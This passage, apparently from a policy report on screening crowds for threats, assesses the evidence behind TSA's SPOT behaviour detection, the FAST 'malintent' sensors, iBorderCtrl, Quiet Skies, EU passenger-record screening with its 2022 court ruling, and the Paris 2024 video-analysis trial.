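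The arrests reveal little about hostile intent. TSA's database listed six possible reasons for an arrest, including suspected drugs, undeclared currency and outstanding warrants, but had no category for terrorism. TSA officials said that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to be investigated for possible terrorist links, but that they rarely if ever heard the outcome. In 2010 they had been unable to say whether SPOT had ever led to a terrorist's arrest.

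Perhaps no terrorist passed through those airports, in which case even a perfect programme would have caught none. The lack of arrests therefore does not show that SPOT failed, but it also leaves TSA with no evidence that the programme worked. A TSA analyst who helped to create SPOT pointed instead to individual cases. One was Kevin Brown, whom officers at Orlando airport picked out in 2008 and who had what they took to be the materials for a pipe bomb. Brown successfully argued that the items were fuel bottles, pleaded guilty to bringing a flammable substance onto an aircraft, and received three years' probation. Witnesses said that he had been rocking back and forth and acting strangely, so an untrained person might well have noticed him too.

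Referrals also depended heavily on which officer was watching. GAO compared 2,199 officers, adjusting for the time each spent observing passengers, and found rates ranging from zero to 26 referrals per 160 hours worked. At least 76 officers were not connected with any referral in two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than any other factor. TSA suggested that this was because airports differed in their passengers, their airlines and how readily local police responded. That is plausible, but TSA could not supply the data to check it.

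Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret some behaviours differently. One way to test this is to show several officers the same recording and see whether they flag the same people. TSA planned such a study for 2014, more than ten years after it began testing the programme.

Subjective rules leave room for prejudice. TSA forbade officers to consider race, religion or national origin, but in 2012 some officers at Boston's Logan airport complained in writing that colleagues were selecting passengers by their ethnic or racial appearance. The DHS inspector general found evidence of "appearance profiling" there, but no indication of racial profiling to meet quotas. At Newark, TSA investigators concluded that one manager had directed profiling on a limited basis, and the agency fired the manager. Five of GAO's 25 interviewees said they had seen profiling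 at their own airports. The SPOT database had no field for a passenger's race, so nobody could establish how common profiling was.

GAO described a 2010 study of a similar programme abroad. Airport security officials there followed up passengers whom observers had chosen for their behaviour more often than passengers chosen at random. The researchers noticed that the two groups looked different, so they repeated the comparison with passengers who matched the flagged group in physical attributes, and the difference in follow-up disappeared. The sample was small, but the researchers concluded that the earlier result came more from profiling than from observing behaviour.

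### The study that favoured SPOT

The best evidence for SPOT came from a validation study that DHS commissioned and published in April 2011. It rightly compared the programme with random selection. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports screened 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT procedures and 71,589 whom they were supposed to choose at random. Passengers counted as "high-risk" if, for example, officers found forged documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or police arrested them. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find such a passenger, depending on the measure.

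Taipale would call this "lift", and even a true figure of 4 would be respectable. GAO obtained the data, repeated some of the analysis and found several reasons to distrust the comparison. The most damaging one concerned arrests. In an invented example, six points lead to extra screening and ten to a call to the police. A passenger selected by SPOT would start the extra screening with at least six points and need at most four more, while a randomly selected passenger would typically start with none and need ten. Screeners would then call the police far more often for the SPOT group, even if both groups were equally likely to be guilty.

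The reasons for arrest fit this explanation. Every randomly selected passenger who was arrested had forged documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most of those arrested in the SPOT group had neither, and were arrested for reasons such as outstanding warrants, public intoxication and disorderly conduct. Police find outstanding warrants when they run background checks, so they will find more in whichever group they have more contact with. GAO judged that the study might have considerably inflated SPOT's advantage in arrests.

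The officers also knew which passengers had been chosen at random. They may have expected to find nothing on those people and searched them less carefully. The contractor trained the officers to treat everyone alike but admitted that it could not fully control what they did. One member of the expert panel that reviewed the study suggested having some officers choose the passengers and others screen them without knowing how they had been chosen.

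Passengers for random screening were not properly chosen at random either. At one airport, officers called out a number that came to mind, such as "seven", and selected the seventh passenger. Elsewhere, local officials exempted types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. The random screening also took place at different times of year from the SPOT screening, with 61 per cent of it between July and September, compared with 33 per cent for SPOT, and the mix of travellers changes with the season. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check procedures, nine of them in the last two months.

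These mistakes do not all favour SPOT. If officials spared low-risk passengers from random selection, the random group was riskier than the travelling public, which would have understated SPOT's advantage. The net effect of all the flaws is unknown, so GAO called the study inconclusive.

A separate part of the study analysed nearly 250,000 earlier referrals and reported that 14 of 41 individual signs were linked to a higher chance of a high-risk outcome. When GAO reanalysed the full data, it found such a link for 18 signs, but another 20 were more common among passengers who turned out to be low-risk. GAO did not rely on its own result because it considered the underlying records unreliable. Until 2010, the database accepted only eight behaviours per passenger, even if an officer had seen more.

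The study's "high-risk" passengers would still have differed from terrorists even if all these flaws had been fixed. A man carrying undeclared cash fears losing it, while someone who expects to die within the hour may feel fear, calm or exaltation, and there are no data on which. TSA looked into studying airport recordings of people who later faced terrorism charges, but concluded in 2012 that most checkpoints had too few cameras, in the wrong positions, and that the image quality was too poor.

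### The department's defence, and the end of SPOT

DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. In a letter of September 2013, it argued that GAO's statistical techniques had introduced errors and that the validation study's flaws were too small to overturn its result. It added that an independent panel had agreed that SPOT was substantially better than random selection. The panel of 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals had met for one day. TSA had not let them see the data, the list of signs or the full final report, and several members said this hampered their work.

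DHS made a better point about the research on lying, arguing that most of the experiments took place in laboratories and involved trivial lies, and so had little bearing on a suicide attacker at an airport. It also said that government research supporting behaviour detection had not been published in journals for security reasons, and that GAO had ignored what passengers say. GAO answered that it had examined the studies DHS supplied, including a classified review. It added that officers talked to passengers after choosing whom to flag, so verbal clues could not justify the choice.

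DHS also redefined the task in its letter, saying that SPOT did not try to identify liars or terrorists but looked for simple emotions such as fear and stress and sent people who showed them for more screening. In support, it quoted the National Research Council's finding that the scientific evidence was strongest for simple emotions. It ended the quotation just before the council gave terrorist intent as an example of a state for which no evidence existed. GAO pointed out that TSA's own strategic plan described SPOT's purpose as "finding individuals with the intent to do harm".

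The department reasonably describes what the officers could see, but in doing so it concedes the main problem. A programme that detects fear at an airport will find people who are afraid of flying, of missing a connection or of the police. SPOT had produced no data that could show whether attackers are over-represented among them.

In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency sent it evidence that the indicators worked. TSA cut its list from 94 indicators to 36 and eventually gave GAO 178 sources in support. Auditors read all of them for GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) and classed 137 as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations, screenshots of medical websites and similar material. Only 20 reported original research, and 3 of those were sound and relevant to the indicators for which TSA had cited them. These 3 sources supported 8 of the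 36 indicators, leaving 28 without valid evidence.

TSA ended the stand-alone programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 staff, with $196 million in funding, to ordinary checkpoint screening. GAO reported that officials cited its recommendation as one of several factors in the earlier decision to reduce the number of officers. Later in 2017, GAO reported that TSA had data on the effectiveness of its passenger prescreening, checkpoint and baggage checks, and explosives-detection dogs, but none for behaviour detection. Those other measures are easier to test because an inspector can hide a dummy weapon in a bag.

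### FAST: a machine for detecting "malintent"

FAST was meant to remove the inconsistency of human observers. DHS defined its target, "malintent", as the mental state of people who intend to harm citizens or infrastructure. DHS gave most of the work to the Draper Laboratory, a non-profit research centre in Massachusetts. Thermal cameras measured small changes in facial temperature, a laser device measured heartbeat and breathing, and other sensors tracked eye and body movements. Software combined the readings and recommended whether a guard should take the person aside.

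DHS described the system as neutral towards gender, culture and age, and said it collected no personally identifying information. The claim of neutrality was optimistic. Judee Burgoon, an expert on automated behaviour recognition at the University of Arizona, told The Economist (*If looks could kill*, 2008) that passengers from repressive countries typically show extra anxiety near security officials, which could cause many false alarms.

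The demonstration that made FAST famous took place in Maryland in September 2008. According to In These Times' *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'*, 140 paid volunteers walked through a pair of trailers fitted with the sensors. The organisers gave each volunteer one of three roles: having no hostile intent, having hostile intent but no device, or smuggling a "disruptive device" past the machine. Volunteers the software flagged went on to more intensive questioning. In SecurityInfoWatch's *New body scanner could detect hostile intentions*, the DHS spokesman John Verrico put accuracy at about 78 per cent for malintent and 80 per cent for deception.

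It is hard to know what these figures measured. The Economist understood that the machine had detected about 80 per cent of the volunteers playing hostile roles, which would be its sensitivity. The machine had also flagged some "innocents", but the organisers would not give details, so the false-positive rate remained unknown. If 78 per cent was instead the share of all volunteers whom the machine classified correctly, the result depends on how many volunteers played each role. If the three groups had been equal in size, a machine that flagged everybody would have scored 67 per cent.

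Suppose FAST detected 78 per cent of attackers and wrongly flagged 22 per cent of everyone else. In a stadium of 80,000, it would flag about 17,600 harmless people. Even if one attacker were certain to be present, only about one flag in 22,600 would be correct. Talking to each flagged person for two minutes would take nearly 590 hours of stewards' time.

With only 140 people, the demonstration could not have shown that the machine was accurate enough for the stadium, even with a much better score. If a machine raises no false alarms among 140 harmless people, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of people tested. In the stadium that would mean up to 1,700 false flags. For one flag in ten to be right when an attacker is present, the rate can be no higher than 1 in 9,900. To show a rate that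 low, researchers would have to test about 30,000 harmless people without one false alarm.

### Why actors cannot stand in for attackers

Developers cannot recruit real attackers for a trial, so they use volunteers who play the part. The system may well learn to recognise these role-players instead of attackers. A volunteer told to hide a secret device has to concentrate, may enjoy the game or feel self-conscious, and is paid whether or not the system detects them. Any of this could change heart rate or breathing. Volunteers in the comparison group walk through the trailer without a task. If the system can tell the two groups apart, it might be detecting effort or excitement rather than hostile intent.

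A real attacker might show stronger or weaker signs than the actor. Fear might strengthen them, as FAST's designers expected, in which case 78 per cent would understate the machine's ability. Training, drugs, conviction or experience might weaken them. The effect on false alarms is easier to predict. They would probably rise, because real crowds have more to be nervous about than volunteers do. In *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S.* (Weinberger, 2011), Tom Ormerod, a psychologist at Lancaster University, said that a fingerprint or iris scan at immigration is enough to raise most legitimate travellers' heart rate. He also expected both passengers and screeners to behave differently once they knew a test was under way.

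Ekman opposed tests with mock terrorists because they do not face a real terrorist's stakes. By that argument, neither a poor result nor a good one would show whether SPOT works on real terrorists.

Role-play can still show whether the sensors work at a distance or whether guards follow the procedure. Measuring false positives, which is half of the validation problem, doesn't require actors. Researchers could run a detector on ordinary crowds for a season and count its flags without acting on them. Almost everyone in a crowd is harmless, so the count would give a good estimate of the false-positive rate, and a high rate would be enough to reject the detector.

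Some detectors avoid the problem by looking for something physical. In 2008, US Army researchers were developing software that analysed how people walk, using videos that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had posted online. The Economist reported that it could pick out someone in a crowd carrying a hidden package as heavy as a large explosives belt. The developers had footage of real attackers to learn from, and a guard can check whether the package is there.

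### The 2011 field test and what became of FAST

DHS knew that laboratory results were not enough, so it planned what it called a research field test. Weinberger reported that the test took place at an undisclosed location in the north-eastern United States and ended in March 2011. Verrico would say only that the location was "a large venue" and not an airport. The planning papers, which DHS released with many deletions, describe an unusually careful attempt to make the test realistic.

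Recruiters looked for 100 to 200 people, preferably with food service experience, and were to offer them paid work at a one-day VIP event. Each participant would come for an interview, return on another day and receive instructions for either a malintent or a no-malintent role. The venue's own guards were to screen them in a passageway there. By late January, more than 285 people had called and over 110 had appointments. Most assumed they would be working at the venue when they came back, although nobody had told them so.

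A job applicant who thinks the job is genuine has more at stake than a volunteer in a trailer, so this was a real improvement. Ormerod found it encouraging that DHS was collecting evidence before making policy, and thought the tests could lead to a more rigorous randomised trial. But the hostile participants were still following a researcher's instructions, and the sample was far too small to measure a low false-positive rate.

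Verrico said in May 2011 that analysts were still working on the results. Meanwhile, the published accuracy figures were not rising. DHS reported 78 to 80 per cent in 2008 and up to 81 per cent by 2010, but only in the laboratory and with contact sensors, which would be useless for a moving crowd. The programme's manager put accuracy in the mid-70s in 2010, and Weinberger cited about 70 per cent a year later. The protocols differed, so these figures do not prove that the machine was getting worse, but they show no progress towards the error rates that a checkpoint needs.

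The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, asked DHS for records of FAST testing since December 2011 and of any future field tests. DHS (2015) replied that it had found 111 pages and was withholding 50 of them entirely, partly because their release might help people to evade the law. The public record seems to contain no accuracy figure from the venue and no official explanation of why the work stopped.

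### iBorderCtrl

Kühne and Paul (2024), in *Gut Feelings and Algorithms*, describe how EU-funded researchers followed American projects when they developed iBorderCtrl, which included an "Automated Deception Detection System". An animated border guard asked travellers questions while software analysed their small facial movements for signs of lying. The project ran from 2016 to 2019. Its developers had tested the lie detector on about 30 volunteers, who answered questions about packing a suitcase, some truthfully and some while acting out a lie.

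iBorderCtrl therefore inherited the weakness of FAST. Software of this kind learns from examples that someone has labelled, and developers call the labels "ground truth". Here the label recorded which role the researchers had given each volunteer. Better software could read faces more accurately, but it would still be learning what a person looks like when pretending to lie to a cartoon guard. The EU's AI Act has since classed lie detectors for border control as high-risk, a category that comes with strict conditions but not a ban.

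Between 2021 and 2024, Kühne and Paul studied German border police, airport security screeners and researchers developing automated systems. They found that all three groups treated harmful intent as something that appears on the body. The police and screeners, however, judged each traveller against the situation, much as SPOT officers were supposed to do, while the automated systems relied on criteria fixed in advance. In Germany such systems had not gone beyond laboratory and field trials. Kühne and Paul knew of only one prototype anywhere, the American system AVATAR, that had become a commercial start-up.

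Human screeners bring the biases that GAO found in SPOT, but they can also ask questions. GAO saw more promise in certain interview techniques, such as asking unexpected questions, than in silent observation. Interviews take time, and SPOT passengers were free not to answer, so stewards cannot screen a whole crowd this way. Interviews suit a steward who already has a reason to approach someone, as Wild had with Abedi.

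## Airline passenger data: Quiet Skies and the EU passenger records system

SPOT officers had a few seconds to judge each passenger in a queue. Airline records give screeners more information at an earlier stage. A booking shows the route, payment method, travel agent, luggage and anyone else on the reservation. Governments in the United States and Europe have used such records to pick out travellers whom no agency already suspected.

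The American programme, Quiet Skies, ran from 2012 to 2025 and produced very few figures. The European Union's system for Passenger Name Records (PNR), the booking details that airlines hold, is still running. Governments must keep statistics on it, so outsiders can estimate how often its hits are wrong.

### Quiet Skies

TSA began Quiet Skies in April 2012 to give extra screening to passengers who were unknown to it but might pose a higher risk. In 2018 it added observation by federal air marshals, armed officers who travel on flights to protect them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*. The programme was separate from the government's watchlist of known or suspected terrorists.

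According to The Points Guy, a travel website, airlines sent passenger details to DHS, which compared them with a "Quiet Skies list" of people whose records had matched rules set by the US border agency. If a name matched, a team of air marshals watched the passenger in the airport and on the plane. TSA described the rules only in general terms. Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, quoted TSA as saying that the rules relied on travel patterns and intelligence, and that DHS's lawyers and its privacy and civil rights offices oversaw them.

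According to AviationPros' *TSA Program Kept Surveilling Some Travelers Without Reason, Audit Finds*, the marshals noted whether the passenger was fidgeting, sweating, trembling or staring. Their checklist, which the Boston Globe obtained, also included stopping or changing direction in the terminal. A writer for The Points Guy reported showing five of the six signs of being "abnormally aware of surroundings" on almost every trip.

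Quiet Skies had the staged structure that Taipale recommended, and its second check, observation by air marshals, used different evidence from the first. But the second check was very weak. If nervous behaviour reveals intent no better than it reveals lies, a marshal's unfavourable notes would multiply the odds that a passenger was dangerous by only about 1.2. Calm behaviour would barely lower those odds, so the observation could hardly clear anyone either.

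### What the inspector general found

The DHS inspector general, the department's internal auditor, reported in November 2020 that TSA had started the programme without setting goals that explained how it would make flights safer, and had no measures to show whether it was doing so. Staff did not always follow TSA's guidance, and some travellers stayed under observation without reason. HSToday, a trade publication, added that no central office made sure the various parts of TSA handled the passenger data properly. The inspector general made two recommendations, both about the missing measures.

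Techdirt's *TSA Oversight Says Agency's Suspicionless Surveillance Program Is Worthless* (2020) reported that Quiet Skies marshals followed about 5,000 people and stopped no terrorists. This is weak evidence about the rules for selecting travellers. By the rule of three, used earlier for FAST, finding no terrorists among 5,000 people is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 1,700. A rule that found one terrorist in every 1,700 travellers it selected would be extraordinarily good. The count would also miss any terrorist who did nothing on the flight and whom the marshals did not recognise.

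TSA could have learned more by also sending marshals to follow some passengers whom the rules had not selected, without telling the marshals which passengers were which. If the notes on both groups had looked alike, that would have shown that the rules, the notes, or both were worthless. TSA could also have checked how many selected travellers later faced terrorism charges, compared with similar travellers whom the rules had not selected.

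### The end of the programme

Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, ended Quiet Skies on 5 June 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), she said the programme cost $200 million a year, had never stopped a terrorist, and had served as a "political rolodex" for the Biden administration. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote that DHS evidence confirmed its concerns about politicisation. Senator Rand Paul called the programme unconstitutional. Empower Oversight (2025), a group that supports whistleblowers, said air marshals had exposed abuses "again and again" since 2018 and had faced leak investigations for it.

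In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025), Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, rejected the political charge and said that Noem was lying about it. Whether officials misused the list is a separate question from whether its rules worked.

The cost is also uncertain. Judicial Watch put it at about $1.2 million in total for the programme's first six years, far below the other figure of $200 million a year. The two figures must count different things, and the salaries of the marshals, who joined in 2018, may explain much of the gap. If the programme cost $200 million a year and marshals followed 5,000 people a year, watching each person cost about $40,000.

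A better defence of Quiet Skies than any of these is that air marshals cannot be on every flight, so TSA has to choose. Even a weak rule would improve on a random choice, and the marshal would be flying anyway. This holds only if the rules beat a random choice, which TSA never measured. There was also a burden on the travellers whom officers watched and took notes on, who had no obvious way to find out why or to correct a mistake.

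### Two comparisons and a review

The EU adopted its PNR Directive in April 2016 and gave member states until May 2018 to put it into national law. Each state runs a Passenger Information Unit. Between 48 and 24 hours before departure, airlines send the unit the booking details of everyone flying into or out of the EU. The passenger or travel agent entered these details, and nobody has verified them.

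Thönnes (2021), a public law researcher, describes two comparisons that the unit's software makes. The first is identity matching, which checks passengers against databases, chiefly lists of wanted people and of objects such as missing passports.

The software also checks each booking against "pre-determined criteria", rules that describe suspicious ways of travelling. This is predictive screening, because a rule can select someone the police have no information about. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which evaluated the directive's first two years, gave examples of what a rule might look for, such as a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers use, a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.

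A member of staff has to examine every hit before the unit passes it on. For a database hit, the reviewer mostly checks a fact, such as whether the passenger is the wanted person or only shares their name. A rule hit is much harder to review, because the reviewer has to judge from a booking whether an odd journey has an innocent explanation.

### How many hits survive

According to the Commission, the software selected 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019, and after review the units passed on 0.11 per cent to the police or other authorities. Per million passengers, reviewers upheld about 1,100 hits and rejected about 4,800. If a reviewer's approval counts as proof that a hit was correct, precision was about 19 per cent.

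Germany publishes more detail because members of the left-wing party Die Linke regularly ask for it in parliament. The 2024 figures come from the German Federal Government's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from its *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

| | Passengers | Selected by software | Upheld by reviewers | Precision after review |
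|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | not given | 0.25% | 0.04% | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | not given | 0.59% | 0.11% | 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 153.7 million | 214,240 (0.14%) | 89,982 (0.06%) | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 176.9 million | 247,042 (0.14%) | 100,406 (0.06%) | 41% |

(Frequent flyers count once for each journey. The German figures are cases, each of which can combine several hits on one passenger and flight.)

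The higher German percentages are probably due to how Germany counted. For 2022, when it counted individual hits, reviewers upheld 87,845 of 441,608, or 20 per cent, which is close to the EU figure. These numbers appear in the German Federal Government's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*, in the introduction to the questions from Die Linke.

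The National Research Council had worried that reviewers would accept the computer's conclusion. Reviewers of passenger data rejected most of the cases the software gave them, so they do exercise their own judgment, at least for database hits. The workload is also manageable because the software selects so few people. If the German unit's staff of about 100 did nothing else, each would review roughly 11 cases per working day.

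A hit that passes review does not show that the passenger is a threat. In Germany in 2025, 76,204 of the cases that reviewers passed on came from searches for objects, and the government has no record of what followed. Officers met 12,819 passengers and confirmed that they were the people on a list. They carried out 5,408 targeted checks, 2,848 enquiries into someone's whereabouts, 2,549 covert observations or checks, 1,556 arrests and 458 refusals of entry. About one in 160 of the cases that reviewers passed on therefore ended in an arrest, and the people arrested were already wanted by the police.

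heise online's *BKA*, a news report on the 2024 figures, called the success rate low because 548 million records had led to only 1,525 arrests. That comparison is harsher than it should be. Airlines send several records for the same journey, so the number of passengers was 153.7 million. Few passengers are fugitives, and even a perfect system would arrest only those few. What nobody can calculate is the system's sensitivity, since no one knows how many wanted people flew under other names.

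### The rules for unknown suspects

The precision figures are weak evidence of how well prediction works, because almost all the hits come from databases. Of Germany's 247,042 cases in 2025, the rules produced 4,615, or 1.9 per cent. The government does not report separately how many of those passed review or what officers found, so the precision of the rules is unknown.

The rules selected about one passenger in 38,000, which would mean about two people in a stadium of 80,000 spectators. Even if every hit were wrong, the false-positive rate would be far below the 1 in 9,900 needed for the stadium in the first section. Narrow rules can evidently keep false alarms down, but rules this narrow may also miss nearly every offender, and the government's figures cannot show how many they miss.

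Germany had 83 rules in use in October 2025, up from 56 in May 2024, but the number of rule cases fell from 6,831 in 2024 to 4,615 in 2025. This suggests that the rules have become narrower. The Federal Police, who guard the borders, were responsible for 53 of the rules, customs for 27 and the Federal Criminal Police Office for three. So most of the rules probably concern smuggling and other border crime, and few concern terrorism.

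Authorities credit the system with some successes, which the Commission collected from member states. A database comparison showed that a man wanted for kidnapping and attempted murder was on a flight from Asia, and police arrested him when he landed. Two men arrested for drug dealing denied knowing each other, but stored records showed that they had sat next to each other on 20 flights in two years. Police already had a suspect in both cases, so neither case supports using the system for prediction.

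The Commission described two cases in which the rules themselves led to an arrest or investigation. In the first, officers found four kilograms of heroin on a previously unknown passenger whose booking fitted rules drawn up after the arrest of other smugglers. In the second, a rule selected a passenger who might have been travelling to a terrorist training camp. Analysts found that the person had made the trip many times while trying to hide the destination, and the authorities later confirmed a link to a violent extremist organisation.

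Smuggling, as in the heroin case, suits this method because customs officers catch many couriers, learn how they book, and can check a rule by opening a suitcase. The training camp case is better evidence for counterterrorism. It partly answers Jonas and Harper, because travel to a camp is a precursor to an attack and is more common than attacks themselves. But the Commission did not say how many such cases there were or how many harmless travellers the same rule had selected. The states that supplied the examples also run the system and had no reason to report its failures.

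### The Court's judgment of 2022

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data. Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, which ruled on 21 June 2022 (C-817/19). The EU court described the system as continuous, untargeted and systematic surveillance of everyone who flies, and as a serious interference with privacy and data protection. But it upheld the directive on condition that governments interpret it much more narrowly than many had.

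The Court noted that at least five in six of the people whom the software selected in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be wrong matches. The Commission's percentages support this for 2018 but give a slightly lower figure, about four in five, for 2019. The Court held that such errors limited the system's suitability without making it unsuitable, since it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. Its suitability depended essentially on the human review. The Court did not say what share of wrong matches would be too high. A 2023 commentary on the legal website Verfassungsblog nonetheless describes the judgment as a warning that high error rates may undermine a system's suitability and proportionality.

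The Court also forbade self-learning systems. It held that the directive, which requires criteria set in advance, excludes software that can change its own criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. Thönnes had written a year earlier that policy papers and a German civil liberties group generally expected self-learning algorithms to produce the criteria.

The Court also noted that people might be unable to find out why such software had selected a passenger. A reviewer would then have nothing to check, and the passenger could not effectively challenge the result in court, for example as discriminatory. This objection would apply to a self-learning system regardless of its accuracy.

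Supporters of machine learning can reply that the ban may lead to deaths if learned patterns catch people whom hand-written rules miss. A model that was trained once, frozen and approved by officials would arguably satisfy the wording about criteria set in advance. The Court's practical objection would remain unless someone could explain why the model had picked out a particular traveller. Better methods of explaining models would weaken that objection if they gave the real cause of the hit.

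The other limits concern what the units may compare, and how:

- Units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. The Court wanted to prevent open-ended data mining across intelligence files.
- Criteria must not rely on race, religion, political opinion, health or similar characteristics, and must not put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage even when the wording is neutral.
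- Criteria must include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour as well as against, and units must review them regularly to reduce wrong hits.
- Reviewers need clear, objective standards. If review leaves no reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the hit on.
- States may cover all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, for a limited time and subject to independent review. Otherwise they must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports.
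- Units may keep everyone's data for six months, but may keep it for up to five years only where objective evidence suggests that a passenger poses a risk.

The requirement to look for favourable circumstances is a sensible remedy for the chance build-up of warning signs that Pollanen described. A rule that also counts innocent signs, such as relatives at the stopover on an unusual route, can lower the false-positive rate without missing many real offenders.

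### Why a flagged person must be able to learn the reason

The Court held that a person affected by a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work, so that they can decide whether to challenge the decision. The authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure. If the case reaches a court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The person must also be able to examine them, except where state security is at risk.

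The argument for this rule is about both fairness and accuracy. A traveller selected for buying a cheap ticket in cash may have a simple explanation, but can offer it only if told what looked wrong. Discrimination is also hard to prove without knowing the rule. And an agency that never hears objections loses its easiest way of finding its mistakes, which matters more when it cannot measure precision, as with the German rules.

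Agencies reasonably fear that smugglers who know the criteria will book differently. The Court's compromise lets a judge see the criteria while keeping them from the public. But travellers cannot challenge a hit they never learn about, and those whom police only observe in secret may never learn about one. The exception for state security is also most likely to apply to terrorism, where a false accusation does the most damage. Even so, the rule gives European passengers more protection than Quiet Skies gave American ones.

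### The system in 2026

By mid-June 2026, 423 airlines were sending data to the German system, which covered about 91 per cent of the country's air passengers but not private flights. Two EU regulations adopted in December 2024 require airlines to send passport details through a central EU router. This should help authorities verify bookings, but the router was not yet running. The German government was still considering whether to extend the German system to other forms of transport.

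Germany has applied the six-month limit almost literally. In 2025 the system automatically deleted 585.5 million records that had reached six months, and kept fewer than 400,000 with the names masked. The limit on flights within the EU has had less effect. At the end of 2025, Germany was processing data on every route into the country from the rest of the EU and 235 outgoing routes. The government says it chooses these flights based on a risk assessment. If the assessment can justify every incoming route, the Court's distinction between selected and indiscriminate coverage has little practical effect in Germany.

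### What differs at a stadium

A ticket seller usually has a buyer's name, email address, payment details and seat numbers. If one person buys four tickets, the seller may not know who the other three spectators are, and resale can change who attends. The seller has no itinerary or luggage record and cannot check the spelling of a name against a passport. Comparing such names with police files, as France did for some groups at the 2024 Olympics, would produce more mistaken matches than at an airport unless organisers also collected dates of birth or identity documents.

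Rules for unknown suspects would work less well. Buying a single seat late is odd in the way a roundabout flight is, but plenty of fans do it. Customs officers wrote the heroin rule after catching other couriers, but organisers do not have a comparable number of captured attackers to study. A search that finds nothing would not show that the rule had failed, because the spectator could still attack with a weapon hidden elsewhere.

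Airline records contain facts such as Salman Abedi's return from Libya four days before the Manchester bombing. His return was alarming only when combined with the intelligence MI5 already held on him. A travel database could have helped MI5 act on that intelligence, but the arena's operator could have done nothing with the flight record alone.

Organisers could close part of the gap by requiring identity documents and travel plans from every ticket-holder. They could not then rely on one of the Commission's main arguments for the directive, that it intrudes less because it uses only information airlines already collect for their own business. A stadium would be collecting the data solely to screen people.

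## Paris 2024: cameras that detected events and not people

For the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris, the French parliament allowed software to analyse live footage from security cameras and alert an operator when it recognised one of eight situations, such as an abandoned bag or a dangerously dense crowd. The software did not need to identify anyone. The state also ran background checks on named people around the Games, but the law kept the records from those checks separate from the cameras.

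The trial tested how well camera software could recognise these situations, which is far easier than judging a person's intent.

### What the law allowed

French cities and transport companies had bought video-analysis software before any law covered it. In July 2022 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, concluded that only parliament could authorise its use for policing public places. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of the trial, also traces the law behind the trial to the disorder at the Champions League final in May 2022. A government review and a Senate inquiry into the disorder both recommended a legal basis for software that could count people and detect crowd surges.

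Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 set up a trial that would end on 31 March 2025. A decree listed the eight situations to detect: abandoned objects, the presence or use of weapons, a person or vehicle moving against the usual flow, a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area, a person on the ground after a fall, a crowd surge, excessive crowd density, and the start of a fire.

The law banned facial recognition, all other biometric identification and any link with other files of personal data. An alert could only draw an operator's attention, and no one could prosecute a person or make any other decision about them based on an alert alone. The police could run the software only on live footage, not on old recordings to look for a suspect. Each use needed approval from a prefect, the state's local representative, who could grant it for up to a month at a time and only for events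 particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. People in the footage had no right to object.

The national railway, SNCF, and the Paris transport operator, RATP, had joined a European project called Prevent, whose software searched for the owner of an abandoned bag by clothing colour and general build. The French law allowed software to detect the bag but not to search for its owner, so both companies cancelled the tests they had planned for 2024.

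Sources disagree about whether the software flagged people. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, describes it as analysing behaviour to find "suspicious" people. The evaluation committee replied to such fears that the software could not identify or categorise anyone, and that an alert contained only the camera, the time and the type of event. Each description fits some of the software's tasks. An alert about crowd density concerns nobody in particular, but an alert about someone on a railway track points to the only person in the picture. Even then, the software applied a rule about where the person was, and the operator could see at once whether the alert was right. SPOT officers could not check their guesses about fear or deception in this way.

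### Setting up the software and answering its alerts

The software's suppliers trained it on short video clips labelled to show, for example, whether someone had fallen. Training ended on delivery, so operators could reduce its mistakes only by changing its settings.

Technicians calibrated the cameras before each event. For each camera, they drew one or more zones on the picture, chose what to detect in them, and set thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre that counted as too many. Because the zones had to stay in place, the cameras could not pan or zoom. Cannes, the only town to take part, has 997 cameras, but most of them move, and it used 17. An interior ministry official had to supervise the work, which limited the time available. SNCF calibrated for nearly two weeks before its early events, while Cannes had four days before its film festival.

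In *Rapport d'information*, a review for the Senate's law committee, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) counted 47 deployments at about 30 events and 70 places. The deployments used about 800 cameras and cost about €0.9 million. The figure of 800 is the sum of the most cameras each user ran at one time. RATP alone rotated through 830 cameras during the Olympics, running up to 300 at once.

At RATP, operators in a separate room checked each alert against neighbouring cameras. If they thought it might be real, they called the security control room, which decided whether to send anyone. SNCF's operators received alerts in their usual video system. The software did not show either group of operators which part of the picture had set off the alert, so they had to search for the reason. An outline around the cause would have made checking faster, but it would have brought the system closer to flagging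 a particular person.

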